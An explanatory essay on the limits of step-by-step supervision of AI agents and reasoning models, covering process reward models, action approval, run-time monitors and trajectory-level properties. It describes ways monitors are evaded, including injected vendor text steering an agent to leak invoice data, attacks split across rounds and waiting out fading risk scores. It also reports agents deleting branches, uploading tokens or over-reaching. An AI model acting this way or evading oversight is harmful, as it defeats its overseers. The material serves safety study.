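# What step-by-step supervision of AI systems misses about whole trajectories

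## Three ways to supervise an AI system step by step

Step-by-step supervision of an AI system means judging its work one piece at a time instead of judging only the result. A scoring model rates each line of a mathematical solution, a proof checker tests each inference, or a person approves each command before a computer runs it. Developers use such checks to train AI systems and to keep them from doing damage in use. But some of what people care about depends on the work as a whole, such as total spending, whether the system kept to its goal, and the combined effect of its side effects. These can be unacceptable even if every piece passes its check.

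### Agents, steps and trajectories

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chatbot built on one answers a question and stops. An agent is a language model with access to tools. When it writes a command, other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes agents that write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. They work with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves more room to misread what the user wanted.

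A step is one unit of this work that someone can judge separately. What counts as a unit varies. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat each line of a written solution as a step, including the last line with the answer. For agents that analyse data, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) bundles three things into step t: the reasoning zₜ, the action aₜ and the observation oₜ that comes back from the environment. If u is the user's request, the history before step t is then

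hₜ = (u, z₀, a₀, o₀, …, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

The trajectory is the full sequence of steps and environment responses in one run. A prefix is the part of the trajectory up to and including the current step, which is the history above plus step t. A window is a limited number of consecutive steps that a check judges together, such as the latest ten commands. A whole-trajectory property is one whose truth depends on several steps at once.

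### Scoring each line of reasoning

Much of the case for supervising steps comes from Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from 2022, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, developers tune the whole system to score well on some final measurement. At the process end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise those parts. Ought's example is working out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The steps of a sensible process are to clarify the question, list candidate papers, check whether each is a randomised trial, assess its risk of bias, discard the papers that fail these checks, and combine the rest. A reader can trust the answer because each step makes sense, even without having seen how similar answers turned out.

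Ought had two reasons for preferring this. First, many tasks that people would like to hand to an AI, such as forecasts over decades or policy decisions, yield outcome data too late or not at all. Second, where an outcome measure exists, a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the job. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), also from Ought, adds that users can inspect the intermediate results and intervene in them.

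As Ought acknowledged, the proposal depends on someone reducing the long task to short tasks that are "independently meaningful". Supervising the short tasks will miss anything that this reduction leaves out.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested the idea on school mathematics with two kinds of reward model, which is a second model that scores what the first one writes. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a complete solution and learns from whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and in this experiment it learned from human labels saying whether the steps so far were correct. Annotators looked for the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that contained wrong information or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. They labelled every step before the mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect.

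*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution calls the numerator x and writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14. A labeller marks each line positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covers lines that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. If the last line were 5x = 6x − 7, the labeller would mark it negative and stop, because labelling ends at the first error. The trained PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and the product of those probabilities is the solution's score.

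Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, sort the uses of such scores into selection at the time of use and reinforcement learning. In selection, the PRM picks the best of many solutions the model has written, or prunes weak partial solutions along the way. In reinforcement learning, the scores become rewards that shape what the model does in future. Lightman and colleagues tested only selection and found PRMs to be the better selectors, but the safety argument depends more on training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that rewarding each correct step trains a model directly to reason in ways that people endorse, whereas rewarding answers may reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. OpenAI also said that nobody knew how far its results would apply outside mathematics.

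Researchers have since applied the method to agents, where the labels are harder to define. Most web searches and file edits are more or less useful, rather than right or wrong like a line of algebra, and their usefulness may become clear only later. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) therefore has human annotators label every action of a tool-using agent for its effectiveness.

### Checking that each inference follows

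A PRM's score is a prediction about a step, whereas stepwise verification is meant to establish that the step follows from what came before. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, the statement A → (B → A), or "if A, then if B then A". Line 1 assumes A, and line 2 assumes B. Line 3 repeats A, citing line 1. Line 4 concludes B → A from lines 2 and 3 and drops the assumption B. Dropping the assumption A as well gives the theorem. To check line 4, a program needs only lines 2 and 3 and one rule of inference. If every line passes, the theorem holds. Proofs are unusual in this respect, and the intuition that a chain of good steps makes a good whole probably comes partly from them.

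*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the two practices by the source of the verdict. A PRM learns to judge steps from labeled examples, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit its errors. A programmatic check needs no labels because it applies a fixed rule, such as requiring an operation to receive and return data of the declared type. However, it can judge only what someone has managed to write as a rule.

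In practice the two mix. Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, a system that uses formal tools to label the steps of solutions and then trains a PRM on those labels. There are also critic models, which are language models that comment in words on each step of a solution. Their comments are judgements, even when they read like verification.

### Approving each action

An agent's command can do harm as soon as it runs, for example by deleting a database, while written reasoning does harm only if someone acts on it. Under per-action approval, an action runs only after a person or a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) permits it. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex distinguishes this from the sandbox, a technical limit on what the agent can reach. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask first, for example before it leaves the sandbox or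 uses the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code has a Manual mode in which it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

Step-by-step supervision is meant to catch harmful actions before an AI system takes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking more initiative than the user intended.

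Asking a person to approve every action is slow, and developers have been using models to review actions instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent at OpenAI that approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. This agent is meant to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaking secrets or destroying data. Anthropic's equivalent is auto mode. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a classifier would replace human approval prompts for new sessions on most plans.

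The term "per-action" overstates what these systems do, because many actions are never reviewed. OpenAI's reviewer doesn't receive actions that stay inside the sandbox, and Claude Code in auto mode allows read-only actions and most edits in the working directory without running the classifier.

### Timing, view and question

Checks differ in when they give a verdict, what material they receive, and what question the verdict answers, though their names tend to blur these differences. The material a check receives is its view, which may be the current step alone, a window, the prefix, or the finished trajectory. A step-level check gives a verdict on each step, whatever its view. An outcome check looks at the final answer or the state that a finished run leaves behind.

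PRMs differ in when they score a solution. In the selection experiments of Lightman and colleagues, the PRM scores a solution that is already complete. In one of the training methods of Uesato and colleagues, the PRM scores steps while the solution is being written. The model proposes 96 candidates for each step and continues from the one with the highest score. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, uses the name PRM for a model that gives the entire trajectory one score against a list of weighted criteria after the run ends, so it is not a step-level check. Unlike a PRM's score, an approval always has to come before the action.

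PRMs mostly judge each step in the context of the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues write the standard score as a function of the problem and all the steps so far, so a PRM that judges step 14 also receives steps 1 to 13. Approval prompts tend to show only the current action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the action is forbidden only because of the file's history.

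Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier ones. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the action itself. To study this difference, they built four versions of the approval screen. The first gives a short description of the action, and the second adds the command's exact arguments. The third adds the user's original instruction and a log of everything that has happened. The fourth organises the same facts around the combined consequence of the action and earlier ones. The reviewer decides at the same point in all four versions.

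A supervisor can also have access to much earlier steps but see only part of what happened in them. The auto-mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands from earlier in the session, but not the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, and the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. In a long session, the software may also condense the transcript to save space. If the user said "don't push" early on, that message may be lost, and the classifier would no longer see the limit.

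Step-by-step checks also differ in what they judge. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use "PRM" for a model that estimates whether a step is correct, and they warn that others use it for a model that estimates whether the solution will end up correct. The two estimates can differ, since a valid line of algebra may not help solve the problem. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the second meaning, and scores an agent's action by the expected chance of eventual success after it and by the progress it makes over the previous step. A proof checker checks whether a line follows from earlier ones. The auto-mode classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is narrower than whether the action serves the user's goal. None of these judgements is about how much the agent has spent so far, and a check may never add that up even when it has access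 to the whole prefix.

### A running example

Suppose a company tells an agent to make its test suite, the automatic tests that its software must pass, run in under ten minutes. The agent may spend at most $500. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, is 90% and must not fall below 85%. The company also keeps three backup copies of its data. Nobody mentions them, but anyone there would expect at least one to survive. A check reviews each action by itself. It allows any purchase under $50, any edit that lowers coverage by less than one percentage point, and the deletion of one backup copy.

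The agent makes 14 purchases of $40 each. It makes 20 edits to the tests, and each lowers coverage by half a point. It deletes the backup copies one at a time until none remains. All 37 actions pass, but the company has gone over budget by spending $560, test coverage has fallen below its floor to 80%, and there is no backup left, though the company wanted to keep one and never said so.

The overspending is resource accumulation, because the agent took more in total than it was entitled to, in amounts that were each small enough to pass. The lost coverage is a failure of goal fidelity. The company wanted a faster suite that still tested its software, but the agent gave up coverage half a point at a time to make the suite faster. The missing backups are cumulative side effects, meaning damage outside the task that built up from deletions that would each have been harmless if the other copies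 had remained. All three can happen without bad intentions. An outcome check that only timed the suite could also pass this run.

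## What a check confined to one step cannot decide

All 37 actions in the running example pass. As long as the check receives only the current action, no choice of limit, including one stricter than $50 per purchase, gives the right verdict on every run. The proof is short, but it first needs a definition of what it would mean for a check on single steps to be enough.

### Properties that split into steps

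Write a trajectory as a sequence of steps, τ = (s₁, s₂, …, s_T). A property P splits into steps if there is some test c on single steps such that, for every trajectory τ,

P holds for τ if and only if c(sₜ) = pass for every t from 1 to T.

Checking each step separately is enough to enforce the rule "Never pay a supplier on the blocked list", because the check can look up each payee. It is also enough to establish that a formal proof is valid, if each step consists of a line together with the lines it cites.

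A budget of $500 does not split. Suppose a suitable test c existed. A run in which the agent makes one $40 purchase and stops is within budget, so c must pass that purchase. If the agent instead makes the same purchase 13 times, c passes every step, so by the definition this run is within budget too. But it costs $520, so no such test exists. The argument holds whether c is a one-line rule, a very capable model or an accountant.

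The argument holds only if the check receives identical information about each purchase. If every request included the account's remaining balance, a test could tell the thirteenth purchase from the first, because the balance in that single step would reflect the earlier purchases.

A property splits into separate checks on each step exactly when every sequence built from steps that occur in acceptable runs is also acceptable. To show that a property doesn't split, it is enough to find an acceptable run that becomes bad when some of its steps are repeated, reordered or left out.

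*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. In the safe run, the agent selects a version of the software that nobody has reviewed, records a review, and then routes customers' traffic to that version. In the bad run, it skips the review. The routing action is the same in both runs, so a check that uses only a list of permitted actions, with no record of earlier steps, must allow it in both or block it in both. A check on the final state would find the breach only after the unreviewed code was live.

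What a per-step check can detect depends on how much of the run it sees. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the term "safety drift" for a run that violates a safety property even though each step is safe in its immediate context. In its example, an agent reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. The paper concludes that per-step monitors fundamentally cannot detect such drift. That is true of a monitor that receives only the email command, but a competent reviewer who also sees the document can refuse the email at that step.

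A single-step test can also guarantee that a run stays within budget if it is allowed to be too strict. In a run of at most 37 actions, a limit of $13.51 per action keeps the total under $500, but it also blocks the first $40 purchase, which was harmless. So the proof rules out a single-step test that is right about every run, but not one that errs only by blocking too much.

### What a counter adds and what it needs

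Let bₜ be the total spent after step t, with b₀ = 0. The check now allows step t only if bₜ₋₁ plus the step's cost is at most $500. After 12 purchases the total is $480, and the check stops the thirteenth because it would bring the total to $520. A record of test coverage works the same way. Ten edits that each lower coverage by half a point bring it from 90% to 85%, the minimum allowed. The check stops the eleventh because it would lower coverage to 84.5%.

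Checking a fixed number of recent purchases limits the rate of spending but not the total. Suppose the company, which already requires each purchase to be under $50, also caps the last five purchases at a combined $250. The cap has no effect, because five amounts under $50 always add up to less than $250. Lowering it to $150 would force an agent that spends $40 per purchase down to an average of $30, but the agent could keep spending at that rate for as long as the run lasts.

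With the counter, the budget does split into separate checks, but each check is on a pair (bₜ₋₁, sₜ) instead of on a step alone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works through a similar case, in which an assistant may not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. The check keeps one counter for each combination of recipient and day, and allows a transfer if the amount already sent plus the new amount stays within the cap. This takes little memory, because once a total has passed its cap, the size of the excess doesn't matter.

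Other properties need a record of events instead of a sum. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in the proof language Lean, and it has three operators for such properties. One tests whether something held at the previous relevant event, another whether a matching event ever occurred, and the third whether a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. The rule "Route traffic only after a review" needs the second operator. Rules can also read amounts from the account. If 60 units of a 100-unit budget are gone, the policy refuses a request for 70 and could admit one for 40.

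All of this depends on someone knowing in advance what to count, though they don't have to know the values. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine from Google, handles the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", where neither the recipient nor the amount is known at the start. A plain list of permitted tools would have to allow a payment of any size to anyone. In *Sapien*, a model instead writes a rule before the run begins that requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. The rule leaves the values blank until the agent has read the list, but someone, or some model, still had to foresee that the recipient and the amount would matter.

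The check must also observe every event that changes the count. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the standard illustration, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. In the running example, the agent could rent a server that bills by the hour, and a counter that adds up purchase commands would record the rental as one purchase and miss the later charges. A coverage record kept inside Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would similarly miss most edits in the working directory, because the classifier doesn't run on them.

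Sankar and colleagues offer their guarantee only if the observations faithfully reflect the environment and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. Zhu and Wang compared their own system with a checker that had access to the full sequence of past effects. The checker blocked every bad sequence in their model, but it let all the operations through in 11 cases where the violation depended on something the sequence did not record, such as the amount of a resource used or whether a piece of evidence was out of date.

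Richer memory also makes the rules harder to audit. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go up and down, and may test them for zero, no program can decide in general whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Spending caps don't have this problem, because their counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number.

Most existing tools don't produce this kind of record. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that monitors that act while the agent is running give guarantees for only one step or a short horizon. It also finds that no current system reliably bridges the gap between safe actions and safe tasks at scale.

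### Safety and liveness

A counter can enforce the budget because overspending happens at an identifiable moment, but violations of some other requirements have no such moment. Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property, following the definitions in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) for programs that run several processes at once. "Safety" in this sense does not mean harmlessness.

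They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states σ, in which a program that ends simply repeats its final state. A property is a set of such sequences. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P contains a prefix that nothing can repair:

if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

P is a liveness property if no prefix is ever beyond repair:

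for every finite prefix α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

"Spending never exceeds $500" is a safety property. Once the agent's thirteenth purchase takes it over the limit, nothing it does later can make the statement true. If the company cared only about the final balance and allowed refunds, a later refund could bring the run back within the limit. "The suite eventually runs in under ten minutes" is a liveness property. The agent might still succeed however badly the work is going, so a check cannot identify any step as the violation.

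Most real instructions combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. The safety part contains every run that, at each point, could still have ended acceptably. The liveness part excludes runs that could always still end acceptably but never do. For "get the suite under ten minutes and spend no more than $500", the safety part is the budget and the liveness part is getting the suite under ten minutes.

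Any property that can be decided by checking each step in isolation is a safety property, because later steps can't undo a failed one. The budget example shows that not every safety property can be decided this way. A property can be breached at an identifiable step even when that step alone isn't enough to reveal the breach.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a run-time monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a violation. The monitor must judge each run from that run alone. It can't allow a bad prefix that later steps might repair, because the program might end before those steps. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. These constraints mean that the monitor can enforce only safety properties.

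A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce every safety property, either. One example is the rule that nobody may have to wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because any breach would happen at an exact moment, but the monitor can't prevent the breach, since time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, halting does prevent it. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. This distinction matters in an example from *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), in which an agent that schedules 5G capacity repeatedly gives lower priority to the part of the network reserved for public safety. Every reallocation passes its local check, but the network misses its mandated recovery time. By the time the deadline arrives, blocking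 any remaining action may not help.

Refusing actions also doesn't help when the agent fails to do its work. Schneider describes a rule that, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes the same point about a gate that refuses wrong bookings. The gate cannot force the agent to make the right booking, so the failures that remain are omissions. Tiffany and colleagues say that their engine provides safety but not liveness. If hostile text persuades the agent to give up on the task, there is no tool call to block.

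Monitors that can hold actions back and insert others are more powerful. Such a monitor could enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by keeping each payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives. Ray shows that a gate in front of irreversible actions cannot do this, because it must release or block each payment before the confirmation arrives. It therefore either risks releasing payments that are never confirmed or blocks some that would have been. Ray's general theorem is that such a gate can enforce a policy without ever blocking a compliant run exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is rich enough to distinguish histories that are still acceptable from those that are not. The theorem assumes that the gate's facts are right. Simple arithmetic can establish whether a transfer exceeds a cap, but detecting personal data in an email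 usually depends on a model that makes mistakes.

Under this scheme, a check with access to the history could catch all three failures in the running example. The budget is a safety property, breached at the thirteenth purchase. The coverage floor is also a safety property, breached at the eleventh edit. A check that can measure current coverage doesn't need the history, because the measurement already reflects every earlier edit. But coverage is only part of goal fidelity. The company also wants a faster suite, which is a liveness property unless someone sets a deadline. "At least one backup copy remains" is a safety property too, breached by the third deletion. It would be as easy to enforce as the budget, but nobody wrote it down.

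Some requirements fall outside the scheme because no single run can satisfy or violate them. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret through some output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor can't determine this from one run, even if it records that run perfectly.

### Rewards on single states and actions

Unlike a gate, a reward in training is added up over a run, and the agent learns to make the sum large. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the reward is Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on how the agent reached the current state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether such rewards can express every task. In one version of the question, a task is a set of acceptable policies,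 where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward expresses the task if it makes all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse.

Some tasks provably cannot be captured by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A simple example is an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. The state is the agent's position. For "always left" and "always up" both to be optimal, left and up must both be optimal choices in every square. But then a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is also optimal, which the task forbids. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule that, under such a reward, any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies must itself be optimal.

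In a smaller example, an agent visits two states once each, chooses action 1 or 2 in each, and must choose different actions in the two states. The rewards for actions 1 and 2 are r₁ and r₂ in the first state and q₁ and q₂ in the second. For the rewards to match the task, r₁ + q₂ and r₂ + q₁ must both be larger than r₁ + q₁ and r₂ + q₂. But the two acceptable sums have the same total as the two unacceptable ones, r₁ + r₂ + q₁ + q₂, so they can't both be larger.

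Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the tasks had no Markov reward. The share of tasks with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

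Adding up a score for each purchase can rank every run within budget above every run over it, which no pass-or-fail test on single purchases can do. If the agent loses one point per dollar, a run that spends $480 scores −480 and a run that spends $520 scores −520. But this penalty doesn't enforce the limit. It gives the agent a reason to save money that the company was happy to spend, and if the reward for a faster suite is large enough, overspending still raises the agent's total score. To make the agent indifferent between spending nothing and spending $480, each purchase would have to score zero, and then the thirteenth purchase, which takes the run over budget, would score zero too.

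These results depend on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the restrictions apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space in which the preferences are stated. If the grid agent's state also records the direction of its first move, a reward function can reward every move that matches it, which solves the problem in the same way as the counter. The theorem applies where the score depends only on a narrower part of the record. It does not prove that process rewards cannot represent whole-trajectory properties, because a language model's state is usually the whole text so far and most PRMs receive all the earlier steps.

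For one kind of task, even a complete record of a single step is not enough to judge whether the system is doing what was asked. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. A full transcript of one round wouldn't show whether a player is following that policy, since a single throw of "rock" is compatible with any strategy that sometimes plays rock.

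### When bad and benign runs look the same

A monitor with unlimited memory can still fail if it never receives the information that distinguishes good runs from bad ones. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in a loop. A person sets one goal, and in each round the agent finds work, does it and stores what it learned, with nobody watching. Common safeguards for such agents retain nothing from earlier rounds, while the agent's own memory carries over. An attacker can therefore split a forbidden capability into fragments and deliver them in different rounds, so that the danger appears only when all the fragments are in memory.

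Let Vᵢ be everything that the monitor receives in round i, including any memory that the agent recalls in that round. Suppose that the whole sequence (V₁, …, V_N) has the same probability distribution in attacked loops as in matched benign ones. Wu and colleagues prove that in this case

P(an alarm in some round | attack) = P(an alarm in some round | benign).

Whether the alarm sounds depends only on the monitor's input and any randomness of its own, so if the input has the same distribution in attacks and in benign loops, the alarm is equally likely in both. A monitor that catches 99% of these attacks will therefore raise a false alarm in 99% of the benign loops, however capable the model behind it is. If the two distributions are close but not identical, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions.

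This assumption is strong. Resetting a monitor between rounds is not enough by itself to satisfy it, because the agent's memory may bring earlier fragments back into the current input, where even a monitor with no memory could recognise them. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their own test attack with split fragments satisfies the assumption.

The running example doesn't meet this condition either. A run with 14 purchases produces a different record from a run with 12, so a monitor that kept the same observations and added them up would catch the overspending. But if the monitor received the names of the items and not their prices, an expensive run and a cheap run could look exactly alike, and storing the names for longer would not separate them. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier partly has this problem with job numbers that the agent may have looked up or invented.

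Evidence from outside the monitor's observations, such as a record of where each piece of work came from, helps in such cases. Wu and colleagues add that if some check on this evidence fires in every attack and in no benign loop, a monitor that uses that check detects attacks perfectly. This half of the result nearly restates its assumption. It also covers only detection, whereas prevention requires the check to run before the harmful action.

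### Risk scores that fade

Some monitors carry a risk score from step to step, multiply it by a factor below one in every round, and block risky actions while the score is above a threshold. Wu and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat this by waiting. With a starting score of 0.8, a factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the score falls to 0.56 after one quiet round and to about 0.39 after two, and the monitor then allows risky actions again. The wait depends on those three numbers and not on the length of the run, so a longer run gives the attacker more rounds in which risky actions are allowed.

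A fading total has the same weakness in the running example, where nobody is trying to evade it. If the counter loses a tenth of its value before each $40 purchase is added, it approaches $400 and never reaches $500, however many purchases the agent makes. Wu and colleagues instead propose a score that stops fading once the loop has broken one of a fixed set of rules. After that, the score also blocks legitimate risky work until someone clears the flag.

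### Chance failures over many rounds

Long runs also give an imperfect check more chances to miss something. If a guardrail misses 5% of attacks, and each of 14 rounds contains an attack, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

A guardrail that is 95% effective in one round is more likely than not to fail within fourteen. Wu and colleagues give this figure and immediately qualify it, because the calculation (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%) treats the misses as independent. A fixed rule that blocks a certain attack will block it again on every retry, so if the attacker keeps sending the same attack, the probability of failure stays at 5%. If the misses never coincide, it reaches 14 × 5% = 70%. The probability is at least 51% if every round has at least a 5% chance of a miss regardless of what happened before, but that is an assumption about the guardrail and doesn't follow from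 the fact that it resets. In Wu and colleagues' own 20-round tests of a safeguard that resets, the share of attacks that had succeeded rose only in the third and eighth rounds.

The figure also assumes an attack in every round. If only a share q of the steps are violations, Ray gives the probability as 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ, where β is the miss rate and H is the number of steps. If one step in ten is a violation, the probability over 14 steps drops from 51% to about 7%. A designer who doesn't want to assume independence can divide the acceptable risk by the number of steps. For a 14-step run with an acceptable risk of 5%, this allows a miss rate of at most about 0.36% per step.

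A more accurate check would catch more of the violations missed in the compounding calculation, because each one is visible in its own step. But it would still pass all fourteen purchases in the budget example, because the violation isn't visible in any single purchase.

### Why the check passes

When every step passes but the run as a whole is bad, the right fix depends on what information the check lacked. It may have lacked only the history, as with the memoryless list in Zhu and Wang's deployment example and with an approval screen that shows a request to send report.csv but not what the agent put in the file. Including earlier steps in the check helps if they contain the missing information.

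A check may also have the whole history but not compute a running total from it. Unlike a counter, which always adds up the purchases, a model with twelve receipts in its context may not total them when it has to say whether the next purchase is reasonable.

A check that runs before an action cannot take into account what the agent will do later. Deleting the first of three backup copies is harmless if the agent leaves the other two alone, but nobody can know at that point whether it will. Zhu and Wang partly solve this by making the agent submit every change of plan and checking all the ways the plan could continue. Their method requires that someone has already described the task in a finite vocabulary of states and effects, and their executable model explored 340 states. Only an outcome check, run after the work is done, can determine whether the test suite runs in under ten minutes.

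Finally, a check's rules may not capture what the operator wants. Wu and colleagues separate unauthorized actions that break a declared rule from those that satisfy every declared rule but are still not what the operator wanted. Their guarantee that needs no model covers only the first kind. The backup deletions belong to the second. A check with a complete record and faultless arithmetic would still allow the third deletion, because its rule permits the agent to delete one copy at a time.

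## Step labels and outcome labels in training verifiers

Mathematics should be the easiest case for step-level supervision. A proof can be checked one step at a time, an error in it causes no harm outside the proof, and for many problems a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Researchers can therefore train one verifier (a model that judges another model's solutions) on step labels and another on outcome labels, and test both on the same problems.

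### The first two comparisons

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They counted both wrong final answers and right answers that rested on at least one wrong step. Human raters checked 200 problems per model for the second kind of error. The process-trained model learned from human-written solutions, and the outcome-trained model learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

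| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The kind of training barely affected the final answers but greatly affected the reasoning behind them. Using an ORM, trained without step labels, to select among the process-trained model's solutions cut hidden errors from 11.4% to 4.4%. Replacing the ORM with a PRM lowered the rate by less than one more percentage point, well within the disagreement between raters.

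The ORM did so well because its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset, whose problems are short and have whole-number answers. A wrong step in such a problem rarely leads to the right answer, so the two kinds of label carry much the same information. They also had the reward model choose at each step instead of among complete solutions, and final-answer error rose by one or two points.

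Lightman and colleagues compared a process reward model (PRM) with an outcome reward model (ORM) on MATH, a set of competition problems. When each model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose one with the correct final answer for 78.2% of problems and the ORM for 72.4%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives this gain as about 8%, in relative terms. OpenAI reports that the gap widened as the number of candidate solutions grew.

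Part of that gap came from flaws in the outcome labels, since a final-answer check accepts a solution that reaches the right number by luck. To separate the effects, Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM in place of human labellers and trained smaller models on three kinds of label: the PRM's verdict on each step, its verdict on the whole solution, and the final-answer check. Models trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of data. Models trained on whole-solution verdicts did clearly better than those trained on final-answer checks, although both methods give one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdict the fairer baseline, because MATH probably exaggerates the problem of lucky answers.

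The two studies are hard to reconcile exactly because Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more step labels than Uesato and colleagues, who trained their PRM on fewer than 10,000 step labels.

### Where step labels come from

Human labellers usually mark only the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a line that builds on a false one. Gadetsky and colleagues write the standard training objective for such labels. If the first error is at step j, the PRM learns to make this quantity large:

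log P(step j is wrong) + Σₜ₌₁ʲ⁻¹ log P(step t is right),

where each probability is conditional on the problem and the steps so far. Steps after j don't contribute. If the solution has no error, the first term disappears and the sum runs over all the steps.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. The best-known method, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish a partial solution several times and counts how often the answer is right. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step before them gets a score of 0.75. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to collect such labels more efficiently. Both methods need problems with a known answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) also covers open-ended proofs. It takes step labels from the proof language Lean and uses them to train a verifier that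 reads only ordinary prose.

Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without any labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and record the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to each sign. They then train the PRM to pick the error positions that look most plausible across a whole batch of solutions. The PRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when judging solutions one at a time.

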